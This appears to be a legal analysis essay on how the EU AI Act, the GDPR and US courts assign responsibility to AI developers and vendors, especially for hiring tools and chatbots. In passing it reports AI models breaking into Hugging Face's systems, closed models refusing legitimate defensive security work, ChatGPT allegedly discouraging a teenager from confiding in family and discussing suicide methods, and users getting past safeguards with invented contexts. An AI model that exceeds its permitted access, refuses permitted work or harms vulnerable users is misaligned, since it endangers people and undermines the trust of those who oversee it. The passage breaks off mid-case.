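A developer might never offer its strongest model to anyone else. Under recital 97, the duties for models do not apply if a developer uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The guidelines therefore count a model as placed on the market if its internal use is essential to a product or affects the rights of people in the EU.

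For example, an AI company that uses an unreleased model to screen its own job applicants in Dublin cannot rely on the exemption, because the screening affects the applicants' rights. The company can probably rely on it if it uses the model to proofread internal memos.

The difficult case is a model that helps build other models. If an internal model writes most of the code for a company's public assistant, the company may be unable to maintain the assistant without that model, and the use may therefore look essential. The company can reply that "essential for providing" a product refers to running the service, not to the research behind it, and the recital does not settle which reading is right.

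A model can cause harm without ever going on sale. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and according to OpenAI's technical report, a research model used only inside the company played the broadest confirmed part. Prompted by this incident, Andrš (2026) asks in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Lawfare) whether the Act covers such models, and concludes that companies cannot assume the models fall outside it.

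OpenAI could argue that an unintended break-in is not an "internal process", and that nobody used the model to make decisions about anyone. It could also argue that it never placed the model on the market, because the Act defines that as supplying the model, and a company that keeps a model to itself has not supplied it to anyone. This second argument is strong because a recital cannot override an article. But if internal use never counted as placing a model on the market, recital 97 would not need to exempt harmless internal use.

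The uncertainty gives a developer some reason to delay a release. The developer can use a powerful model for months to speed up its own research while claiming that the model is not on the market. Neither the recital nor the guidelines require it to report that claim, so the AI Office may learn of the model only after an incident.

### Inspection and recall

The case for the open-source exemptions is strongest for small developers and their users. A research group that earns nothing from its model may be unable to afford an EU representative or up-to-date documentation. Once the weights are public, outside researchers can look for flaws that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient data to a supplier. According to Franzen, Mistral similarly argues that cybersecurity teams need a model they control because closed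 models sometimes refuse legitimate defensive work.

If the AI Office orders a provider to withdraw an open model from the market, the provider can comply by deleting the files from its own pages, which doesn't affect the copies that others have downloaded. Those copies don't receive improvements automatically either. Mistral has acknowledged that Large 4 could make attacks on other people's systems easier and plans to strengthen the safeguards over the coming months. Cornelißen notes that a company that runs the weights itself will benefit only if it installs the new version.

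An open release also leaves more work to adopters. Mistral stated in *Model weights*, its documentation for earlier open models, that these models were "not tuned for safety" because it wanted users to test and refine moderation themselves. A bank with its own AI team may prefer this, but a small firm that builds a CV-ranking tool on a free model from outside the EU has a much harder task. The firm is the provider of a high-risk system and must show that the tool works as the Act requires, but the model's developer owes it no documentation under Article 53 and does not need an EU representative whom the firm could ask. The firm can insist on a written agreement under Article 25(4), and it should choose another model if the developer does not answer.

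American policy favours openness even where the risk is greatest. White House guidelines completed in August 2026 call for makers of closed models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities to submit them voluntarily for government testing before release. Open models from American companies are exempt (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). An American developer can therefore avoid the test by publishing the weights, even though testing before release matters most for open models, which the developer cannot withdraw. The EU's decision to deny its open-source exemption to models with systemic risk is easier to defend.

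The size of the largest open models makes their spread somewhat easier to control. According to Cornelißen, the standard version of Large 4 needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, so most companies will use it through a data centre or a hosting firm. Hosting firms need a separate licence, which Mistral could use to require them to install safety updates and cut off customers who misuse the model. The same licence term also rules out the open-source exemption.

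## Processor or controller of personal data

The GDPR already applies to every CV that the hiring tool reads, but the AI Act's high-risk duties do not take effect for another year. A vendor usually prefers to be a processor, which has fewer obligations than a controller.

Under Article 4, a controller decides why and how personal data are processed (the "purposes and means"). Processing covers almost anything a firm can do with data, from collection to deletion. Firms that make these decisions together are joint controllers. A processor is a separate firm or body that handles the data on a controller's behalf.

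| Subject | Controller | Processor |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Has a lawful basis for each use and keeps to the stated purpose | Uses the data only on the controller's documented instructions |
| People affected | Informs them and answers their requests to see, correct or delete data | Helps the controller to answer |
| Risk | Assesses the impact of high-risk processing in advance | Helps with the assessment |
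| Security | Protects the data | Protects the data |
| Data breaches | Reports them to the authority within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Tells the controller without undue delay |
| Other firms | Hires only processors that offer sufficient guarantees | Gets the controller's authorisation before hiring a sub-processor |
| End of the contract | Decides how long to keep the data | Deletes or returns the data |

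Joint controllers have a controller's duties for the processing they decide on together. They must agree on how to divide these duties, but a job applicant can ask either of them for her data regardless of that agreement. Under Article 28(10), a processor that starts to determine the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing.

### A test of fact

In its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, published in August 2024, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says that a firm's role depends on who has real influence over the purposes and means of processing, and that a contract does not necessarily settle it. This matters in recruitment because the contract often starts from the vendor's own template, as the ICO found when it audited vendors.

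Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, applied the same test to AI suppliers in June 2026, after a three-month pilot project with the technology company Eggsplain. Its report on roles in fine-tuning, *Ansvarsroller enligt GDPR vid finjustering av AI-applikationer* (2026), distinguishes essential from non-essential means of processing data. The essential means include which kinds of data to use, whose data, and for how long. A processor can choose non-essential means, such as the software, working methods and some security measures, without becoming a controller, as long as it stays within its client's instructions.

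The French regulator, the CNIL, instead lists hardware, software and security among the essential means in its guidance for AI developers. Read literally, this would make many ordinary hosting companies controllers. A vendor has better grounds for relying on IMY's version, because it follows the joint guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities.

An authority has to apply the test separately to each use of the data. A vendor can therefore be a processor when it stores an employer's applications and a controller when it studies the employer's support requests to improve its own customer service.

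### Three judgments of the Court of Justice

In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German education company ran a page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about them. The company argued that it was not responsible for Facebook's processing. The Court held that it was a joint controller because it had set up the page and could choose the criteria for the statistics. It did not need access to the personal data to be a joint controller.

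In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothes shop embedded Facebook's "Like" button, which sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they never clicked on it. The Court held that the shop was jointly responsible for collecting and transmitting the data, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards.

*Russmedia* (2025) concerned a Romanian marketplace where an unidentified person had posted a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The company removed it within an hour, but other websites had already copied it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), explains that the marketplace was a controller because the data reached the public only through its site. The company had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication and check that the advertiser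 was the person shown or had her explicit consent. It could not avoid these duties by relying on the EU's liability exemption for hosting services.

In the first two cases a customer argued that the platform was responsible, and in the third the platform argued that its user was. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reads *Russmedia* as covering marketplaces that process personal data in users' content for their own commercial purposes. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU’s Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* describes the judgment as combining established principles without adding fundamentally new ones.

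Woods (2025), a law professor, notes disagreement about how far its points apply to other situations. A job board that publishes CVs closely resembles the marketplace. A tool that ranks applicants privately for one employer publishes nothing, so its vendor's role depends more on whether the vendor also uses the applications for its own purposes.

### The hiring tool, stage by stage

Under the CNIL's guidance, a developer that trains a language model on public internet data is a controller because it chose both the purpose and the data. In the ICO's consultation, developers accepted this role for the development stage, but not for their customers' later use of the models.

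The integrator is in the same position if it tunes its scoring scheme on past applications to sell the tool to many employers. According to IMY's report, a supplier that fine-tunes a model on its own initiative is normally a controller, because it decides that the model needs tuning, which data to use and what to do with the result.

Suppose a retailer selects five years of its own job applications and asks the integrator to fine-tune the model on them to predict which sales staff will stay for a year. The retailer also decides how to test the result, while the integrator chooses the training software and some technical settings. Under IMY's approach, the retailer is normally the controller and the integrator its processor.

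The integrator's role changes if the retailer hands over its whole archive and asks only for "better matches", because the integrator then decides which records matter and what a good match is. In one of the ICO's examples, a consultancy that receives only high-level instructions and relies heavily on its own judgement could be a joint controller. The retailer could not avoid this outcome by signing detailed instructions that the integrator had drafted if nobody at the retailer understood them or could change them.

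The two firms may also decide together to develop the tuned model further and sell it to others. IMY would assess this as a new activity, for which the firms are probably joint controllers. Joint control requires both firms to help decide why and how the data are used, so a shared commercial interest isn't enough. The earlier tuning for the retailer can remain ordinary processor work.

When a recruiter uploads two hundred CVs to an AI tool and receives a ranking, IMY's starting point is that the employer is the controller, because it chooses the purpose, the data and what happens to the result. An integrator that runs the tool on its own servers may be a processor. If the employer runs the tool on its own servers and the integrator cannot see the data, the integrator normally has no GDPR role in that use.

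The ICO is more sceptical of vendors of closed models, which customers can use but cannot inspect or fundamentally change. It considers the developers of these models unlikely to be mere processors at deployment, because their choices of training data, architecture and safeguards partly determine in advance how the model will handle a customer's data. This makes joint control more likely.

Technology companies and trade bodies objected that developers have too little control over their customers' purposes. One company argued that joint control creates confusion and that clear contracts would work better. Five of the seven respondents who used the survey form agreed with the regulator's initial analysis, but seven respondents are too few to show what the industry thinks. The regulator kept its position after the consultation.

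The objection has some merit for a general-purpose model. Its developer decided how the model processes text, but the employer decides whose CVs to submit, for which vacancy, and how long to keep the ranking. On IMY's account, these are the essential decisions. The ICO's argument applies better to the integrator. If the integrator set the scoring criteria and the employer can neither see nor change them, the employer has hardly decided how to assess its applicants.

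According to the ICO, a developer may be able to remain a processor if the customer can influence both the purposes and the means of processing, and the developer gives the customer enough information to verify that the processing is lawful. An integrator that wants this lighter role should therefore explain its scoring scheme and let employers change it.

The integrator wants to train the next version of its tool on the applications it has ranked. Some respondents told the ICO that a developer could do this as a processor, since its clients also benefit from a better product. The ICO rejected this argument because a developer that uses data for its own purposes is a controller for that use, even if its clients benefit.

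The integrator then needs its own lawful basis, and the employer must agree to share the data with it as a separate controller. *Who is responsible for personal data when an AI model is fine-tuned?* (2026), from the Swedish law firm Fylgia, warns that a standard agreement describing the supplier as a processor for everything may not be enough. Such an agreement misstates the supplier's role in this use of the data.

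| What happens to the applications | Integrator's likely role | Employer's likely role |
|---|---|---|
| The integrator collects CVs itself to develop the tool | Controller | None |
| It tunes the tool for one employer, which sets the purpose and selects the data | Processor | Controller |
| It ranks applicants on its own servers, with criteria the employer understands and can change | Processor | Controller |
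| It ranks them with fixed criteria that the employer cannot examine | Joint controller, on the ICO's approach | Joint controller |
| The employer runs the tool alone on its own servers | None | Controller |
| The integrator reuses applications to improve the tool for every client | Controller | Controller for sharing the data |

### Recruitment vendors in the UK

The ICO audited developers and suppliers of AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024. Its *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports several cases in which vendors had wrongly called themselves processors and, as a result, had not complied with data protection principles. Some had tried to pass all responsibility to the recruiters using their tools. Their contracts were usually vague, and some appeared deliberately broad.

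One vendor, identified only as Organisation B, had compiled a large database of possible recruits, using profiles from data vendors and public job-networking sites. Recruiters searched it with an AI tool. The contract designated the vendor as a processor and the recruiters as controllers, so the vendor had not identified a lawful basis for its work. But the vendor had built the database and trained the tool before it had any clients. The ICO concluded that the vendor was the controller in practice, because recruiters could not have controlled processing that happened before they were involved.

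Another vendor, which assessed candidates through games, reused their information to develop its tool and other products, but its contracts did not mention this. To discover the reuse, even an employer that read its contract carefully would have had to ask where the vendor's training data came from.

The ICO's audits produced 296 recommendations, covering every aspect of compliance. The vendors fully accepted 97% of them and partly accepted the rest. The ICO published no names and announced no fines. The audits cannot show how common misclassification is, because they were voluntary and the report does not count the misclassified vendors. But firms that expected to fail badly had little reason to volunteer, so the audits may well understate the problem.

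### Microsoft in Austrian schools

Microsoft has since lost two decisions in the dispute in which it named a school as the controller. In 2023 the father of an Austrian pupil asked what data Microsoft 365 Education held about her, and did not get a full answer. The privacy group noyb filed complaints on her behalf in June 2024. Microsoft's American parent company argued that its Irish subsidiary was only a processor and that the parent was a sub-processor.

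Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, disagreed in a decision of 9 October, its *Bescheid* (2025). Its main evidence was Microsoft's own information sheet for Austrian schools. According to this document, the company used data for purposes such as business modelling, internal reporting and improving energy efficiency. Microsoft dismissed it as a customer-oriented marketing paper. The authority replied that Microsoft had published it, and had admitted in the proceedings that it processed data for some of its own business activities.

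The finding covered only those activities. The authority left open the possibility that Microsoft was a processor or sub-processor when it only supplied the software. It also held that the American parent was a controller despite the Irish subsidiary's role, because the parent developed the product, set company policy and made the fundamental decisions.

The school and the education ministry were joint controllers, but at the hearing ministry officials could not explain which cookies the product used or what "business modelling" meant. The authority had the impression that Microsoft had not told the ministry everything during the contract negotiations. It still found that the school and ministry had infringed the pupil's rights, and did not accept their lack of access to some of the data as an excuse. Following *Fashion ID*, it did not hold them responsible for how Microsoft used the data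 for its own purposes after receiving it.

The authority gave Microsoft four weeks to provide the missing data and explain its purposes in terms the pupil could understand. Microsoft also had to disclose whether any data had gone to LinkedIn, OpenAI or the advertising company Xandr. The school and the ministry had ten weeks to complete their own answers. The decision included no fine.

Microsoft appealed on 11 November 2025, according to the case log in noyb's *C079-01 Microsoft Corporation*. No court seems to have ruled on the appeal by early December 2026, so the authority's reasoning could still be rejected.

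The second decision, of 21 January 2026, concerned whether the cookies were lawful. Microsoft again argued that it was only a contractor or subcontractor and that the Irish authority had jurisdiction. According to heise's *Not allowed*, the Austrian authority rejected both arguments and ordered the company to stop using non-essential cookies on the pupil without consent. Microsoft maintained that the product met all required standards. noyb (2026) adds that neither the school nor the ministry said it had known of the tracking cookies before the complaints.

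### Google and its Irish subsidiary

Google LLC, the American company, used its corporate structure similarly. When someone asked it for their personal data, it passed the request to Google Ireland and said that subsidiary was the sole controller for European users, according to a newsletter from Conformally, which sells compliance software.

The Datenschutzbehörde decided on 17 December 2024 that the two companies were joint controllers for all Google services in the European Economic Area, and that Google LLC had partly violated the person's right of access. noyb's *C054 Google LLC* logs an appeal by the company in January 2025 and lists the case as pending. It also summarises a statement from the Irish authority, which had no doubt that Google Ireland was a controller but had never investigated who actually made the decisions at Google. The Irish authority had therefore not tested the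 company's account of its roles.

A firm's claims about its role can also delay a case. In a separate case about YouTube, Google's lawyers argued that the complainant had named the wrong company. Austria had transferred that complaint to Ireland in January 2019, and the Irish authority returned it almost four years later, saying it lacked jurisdiction. PPC Land's *Austrian authority orders YouTube to honor data access request after 5-year case* reports that Austria's data protection authority rejected Google's objections. noyb says the authority ordered the company to give the user full access to his data, and blames Google's arguments about Irish jurisdiction for much of the delay.

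### Making users responsible for their inputs

A chatbot company can also try to move responsibility to its users. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, set up a taskforce to coordinate their investigations of ChatGPT. The taskforce's May 2024 report considered terms that make users responsible for what they type.

The taskforce's preliminary view was that such terms cannot transfer a company's GDPR responsibilities to users. A company that opens a chatbot to the public has to expect that people will enter personal data. If that data becomes part of the model and reaches other users, the company remains responsible and should not argue that its terms prohibited the input. The report did not penalize OpenAI, as the national investigations were still under way.

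Unlike a member of the public, an employer can itself be a controller. If an integrator's terms forbid recruiters to upload health information and a recruiter uploads a file containing it anyway, the employer is responsible for its own breach. But the integrator would have a weak defence if it then trained its next model on that file.

### Vendors that act on instructions

Many vendors are processors and should remain so. Some vendors the ICO audited built their tool without personal data and gave each recruiter a separate version. They trained and tested each version only on that recruiter's applications, following the recruiter's instructions. The ICO presents this as good practice and contrasts it with feeding every client's data into one central model.

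A customer with enough bargaining power can make even a very large supplier follow its instructions. The EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, noted in July that the European Commission had issued binding instructions to Microsoft and its sub-processors for the Commission's use of Microsoft 365. A school or small employer would struggle to get the same terms.

Treating every vendor as a controller could also weaken applicants' protection. A processor must follow its client's instructions and return or delete the data when the service ends. A controller can choose its own purposes if it has a lawful basis for them, which may be only a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the applicants' interests. A vendor that wants to train its next model on CVs may therefore volunteer to be a controller. In that case, the employer protects applicants better by insisting on a processor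 agreement and checking that the vendor follows it.

This is a good reason not to assign the controller role to a whole class of vendors in advance. It is a weaker objection to findings like those against Organisation B and Microsoft, which were already using data for their own purposes. Each finding required the firm to justify that use and did not authorise it.

Joint control also has practical drawbacks. A trade body warned the ICO that the stronger party may push its obligations onto the weaker one, and that requests from individuals may take longer to answer. The ICO replied that joint controllers do not have to share every task equally. In *Is anyone really a processor in the age of AI?*, Duhs (2026), a data protection lawyer, describes a general trend among courts and regulators towards finding that firms are controllers. Duhs argues that companies can gain customers' trust by accepting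 the role where it fits, and that the required analysis is often easier than they fear.

### How far data protection law reaches into safety

A vendor that turns out to be a controller has to do more than publish a privacy notice. The ICO expects recruitment vendors and employers to monitor their tools for inaccuracy and bias, and to correct any they find. A tool that is merely better than random may not be fair enough, depending on the decision and how much humans are involved. Some of the audited tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity from their names, often without a lawful basis or the candidates' knowledge.

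Controllers must also assess high-risk processing before starting it, and this assessment can cover discrimination as well as loss of privacy. The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone, such as an automatic rejection. The UK relaxed its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets employers use such decisions more easily if they provide safeguards, as National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools* explains.

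These duties apply only where someone processes personal data. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon may be dangerous without revealing anyone's personal data. The GDPR also does not require a conformity assessment before a product goes on sale. IMY notes that if a tool simply fails to work as promised, the supplier's liability to its customer depends mainly on their contract and other laws.

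The largest gap concerns suppliers that never handle the customer's data. An integrator that installs its ranking tool on an employer's servers and keeps no access has no GDPR role when the tool ranks applicants, although it remains the controller for any personal data it used to develop the tool. This arrangement is often better for privacy, since fewer firms hold the CVs. But if the scoring scheme puts women with career breaks at the bottom, only the employer owes the applicants data protection duties for the ranking, and it may be unable to fix the scheme. Recital 78 of the GDPR only encourages makers of such products to design them so that controllers can comply. Under the AI Act, the integrator will owe a provider's duties from December 2027 even if it never handles applicants' data.

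## Roles argued in North American courts

The United States has no general law that assigns roles to AI firms as the AI Act does. When an AI product harms someone, lawyers therefore argue over whether older law makes the firm an employer's agent, a consumer reporting agency, a product manufacturer or a publisher. A firm usually claims a role that carries no duty to the injured person, such as software seller.

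The outcomes of these cases differ in weight. In a ruling on the merits, the court decides who is responsible after examining the evidence. A ruling on a motion to dismiss comes much earlier, and a plaintiff who defeats the motion has not yet proved anything. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls such a motion a legal "So what?", because the defendant argues that the plaintiff has no claim even if every allegation is true. A settlement decides no legal question, though its terms can change how a product works.

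| Case | Role the firm claimed | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Mobley v. Workday | Software vendor | Early rulings; hearing on class claims due in March 2027 |
| Louis v. SafeRent | Supplier of a score | Early ruling in 2023, settlement in 2024 |
| Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic | Supplier of a background check | Ruling on the merits in 2023, then an appeal |
| Kistler v. Eightfold | Analyst of data from applicants and employers | Complaint filed in January 2026 |
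| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Supplier of a service and of protected speech; for Google, an unconnected company | Early ruling in 2025, settlement in 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Supplier whose user broke the terms | Defence filed in November 2025 |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Operator of a chatbot that answers for itself | Ruling on the merits in 2024 |
| People v. OpenAI Foundation | Developer facing an industry-wide problem | Complaint filed in November 2026 |

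### Employer's agent or software vendor

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday under federal laws against race, age and disability discrimination. Workday argued that those laws did not apply to it because a software vendor is neither an employer nor an employment agency.

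The statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, the federal judge in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (Lin, 2024) held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. The judge found that Mobley had plausibly alleged this, because he claimed the software recommended some candidates and rejected others rather than just applying employers' criteria by rote. Workday's website supported his claim by advertising "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

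At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor whose tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The vendor knows this, but the employers do not. The lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew what was happening. Lin concluded that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that situation unless the vendor could be liable as an agent.

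Workday also argued that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for their agents, not the agents themselves. It relied on a 1993 appeals court ruling that individual supervisors cannot be sued under these laws. Lin held that Workday had raised the point too late and was wrong in any case. The 1993 court wanted to protect people with limited resources, and it reasoned that employers already control their own staff. Workday is a large company, and Mobley did not allege that its customers tightly controlled its tools.

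That last step is hard to reconcile with the ordinary law of agency. The standard American definition, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), requires an agent to act on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". Workday could argue that it is not its customers' agent if they do not control the tools. The likely answer is that control can be loose. A company's outside lawyer is its agent, although the company rarely tells the lawyer how to draft a contract. Similarly, an employer that can switch off a screening tool or change what it looks for may have enough control to be the principal, even if the vendor shapes individual decisions.

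Workday's argument that it was a vendor succeeded on other points. Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it found candidates for employers, as such agencies do. She also dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. The remaining federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to.

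In June 2026 Lin allowed further claims under California's employment discrimination law. Workday had argued that its liability as an agent should depend on its customers' liability. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that she instead held an agent directly liable under that law for its own part in the regulated activity. A vendor in this position therefore can't defend itself by showing that its customer acted innocently. The plaintiffs also alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its Californian headquarters, and this was enough to bring applicants from other states within the law.

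The age claim has become the largest part of the case. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let it proceed as a collective action that other applicants over 40 could join. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), Mobley had to meet only a "low bar", which he did by alleging a single policy of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen people. Workday later argued that the federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims at all. HR Dive reports that Lin disagreed, in part because the federal employment regulator has long held that the law covers applicants. In July 2026 she refused Workday permission to appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

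On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to end the collective action, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday still calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions, but it now also argues that whether it acted as an agent would have to be judged job by job. It says two different companies built the three features at issue, each customer switches them on and configures them, and recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject.

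Workday adds that for most of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same result, rejection or silence, both at the 112 employers that had enabled a feature and at the nearly 500 that had not. This comparison bears on whether 15,000 people have enough in common to sue together, but it is weak evidence about bias, since most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. If Lin accepts the argument, Workday could remain an agent in principle and still face few claims, because a single rejected applicant can rarely afford to prove how one employer had configured the software. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

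### Score supplier or decision-maker

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment in 2021 with a housing voucher that would have covered most of her rent. SafeRent's screening software gave her a score below the landlord's minimum. She had references showing 16 years of on-time payment, but the management company told her it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

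SafeRent argued that it only supplied a score and that landlords decided whom to accept. In July 2023 a federal judge let the main housing discrimination claims proceed. The Fair Housing Act forbids making housing unavailable for discriminatory reasons, and this ban is not limited to landlords. Louis and the other plaintiffs alleged that the score gave too much weight to credit history and ignored the voucher, even though the voucher made the rent much more likely to be paid.

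The parties then settled for about $2.3 million, and the court approved the agreement in November 2024. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing. For five years, it may not score voucher holders unless independent experts have validated the scoring model. This remedy would have made little sense against the landlord, which could have stopped using the score but not changed how SafeRent calculated it.

The same company won on a similar argument in the same month of 2023. Under its earlier name, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, it had supplied a Connecticut landlord with a product that searched criminal records. The product reported a disqualifying record, a shoplifting charge that prosecutors had dropped, for Mikhail Arroyo, a man with severe disabilities whose mother wanted him to move in with her. After a trial, the judge held that the company was not liable under the Fair Housing Act because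 the landlord had chosen which offences counted and how far back to look, and had made the decision itself. But the judge found that the company had breached the Fair Credit Reporting Act by obstructing the mother's request for her son's file. The plaintiffs appealed.

Differences between the products help explain the different results. The criminal records tool matched records against a list the landlord had set, which is close to what Lin called implementing criteria in a rote way. SafeRent had designed the score and did not show landlords how it weighed the information. But the cases had also reached different stages, and SafeRent might also have won at trial. The Massachusetts judge had to assume that landlords relied on the score as the plaintiffs alleged, while the Connecticut judge had heard witnesses describe what the landlord did.

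### Consumer reporting agency or analytics supplier

A firm cannot avoid the Fair Credit Reporting Act by arguing that somebody else makes the decision. The Act covers consumer reporting agencies, which regularly assemble or evaluate information about people, for a fee, and report it to decision-makers such as employers and lenders.

In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in a California state court. Eightfold's software rates candidates for large employers. The applicants allege that Eightfold combines applications with data from other sources on more than a billion workers, and scores each candidate from zero to five on how likely they are to succeed. They argue that the score and the profile behind it are consumer reports, and they also rely on a California law on investigative reports.

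If they are right, Eightfold would have to follow reasonable procedures to ensure the greatest possible accuracy, show people their files and investigate the errors they report. Employers would have to get an applicant's permission before ordering a report and give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. These duties apply without proof of discrimination. An applicant whose profile wrongly shows a two-year gap in employment could have it corrected without knowing whether the gap led to her rejection.

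Eightfold replied publicly that it does not scrape social media and works with data that candidates share or customers provide. If so, it more closely resembles a seller of software that employers use to process their own files. Federal Trade Commission staff wrote in 2011 that selling such software does not make a company a consumer reporting agency, because the seller does not itself assemble or evaluate information. The argument for treating Eightfold the same way is good if each employer's data stay separate, but weaker if Eightfold uses what it has learned from one employer's applicants, or from public profiles, to rate another employer's applicants.

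In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance saying that the Act can cover algorithmic scores of workers, but it withdrew the guidance in May 2025. In early 2026 the case was still at its first stage, and the court had not ruled on Eightfold's legal role.

### Product maker or publisher

Manufacturers' strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, does not extend to the ideas in a publisher's books. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia did not have to compensate two readers who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on it. A chatbot company therefore benefits greatly if a court sees its product as more like a book than a machine.

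Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. Character Technologies argued that it supplied a service, not a product, and that the US Constitution protects the chatbot's words because users have a right to receive speech.

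In May 2025 the federal judge refused to dismiss most of the claims. She was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. She allowed Garcia to bring product liability claims over defects in the app's design, such as the lack of effective age checks, but not over the ideas the app expressed in conversations.

The distinction between design and speech prevents a company from avoiding every design duty merely because its product communicates, but it can be hard to apply. A chatbot's tendency to encourage emotional dependence results from how the company trained and configured it, but shows up only in words. The company can therefore call any complaint about a reply an attack on speech, while the family can call it a complaint about design.

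Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a better-known protection, also fits chatbots badly. It prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, so it is hard to argue that someone else provided them.

Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so the case never produced a decision on whether the app was defective. Other plaintiffs have continued to use the product theory. The first two counts in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) are strict product liability for a design defect and for failure to warn.

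### How Google stayed in the Garcia case

Google said it was entirely separate from Character Technologies and had not created, designed or managed any part of the app. But the company's founders had worked on language models at Google before leaving to start it. Google also supplied the company with cloud computing, and in August 2024 it licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders.

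The judge kept Google in the case on two theories. Under the first, a component maker is liable if the component is defective, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that the model behind the app had originated at Google and that Google had contributed staff, technology and money to its development.

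This rule normally protects suppliers. A company that sells standard screws is not liable for every machine that contains them, because it cannot study each design. A developer that offers a general-purpose model to thousands of unknown customers can make the same argument. The argument is weaker when the developer's engineers help a particular customer adapt the model, because the developer then knows the product and can influence its safety.

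The other theory was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia alleged that Google's staff had earlier warned of the dangers of such chatbots, and that the app could not have run without Google's computing services. A cloud provider whose staff had given no such warnings would be much harder to hold liable, even if it sold the same service. The case settled before any court tested whether the warnings existed as she alleged or whether Google's help was substantial.

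### The user who broke the terms

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had discussed methods with him. They say the company's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations.

In its formal answer of November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Raine's death and attributed the harm, in part, to misuse and unauthorised use. Its terms require parental consent for users under 18, and forbid seeking help with self-harm or getting around safety measures. Users also accept that they rely on the output at their own risk. OpenAI added that ChatGPT had directed Raine to sources of help more than 100 times.

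In this defence, the company casts the user as someone who broke the contract and argues that the breach caused the harm. Californian law accepts misuse as a complete defence only if the use was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A written ban suggests that the company did foresee the use, because companies seldom forbid what they have not foreseen. OpenAI's flagging system is stronger evidence of foresight, because it was built to detect this use.

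The terms are also weaker when the user is a child. In California, a minor can usually cancel a contract, and if the minor dies, the heirs can cancel it. A clause limiting the company's liability may therefore not protect the company in the cases where it most needs protection.

The defence still has some merit. No system can prevent every determined user from getting a harmful reply. If a user defeats several safeguards by repeatedly inventing false contexts, that is relevant to whether the design was reasonable, and a jury may reduce the damages to reflect the user's share of the fault. A court would have to consider how much effort the evasion took and whether the company could have ended the conversation once it recognised the danger.

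OpenAI's answer is a pleading, so it shows the company's argument, not a court's ruling. In mid-November 2026 the company still faced several lawsuits over suicides, delusions and violent crimes, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

### A chatbot with its own responsibility

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. He bought full-price tickets, but the airline refused his claim because another page of its website ruled out applications after travel.

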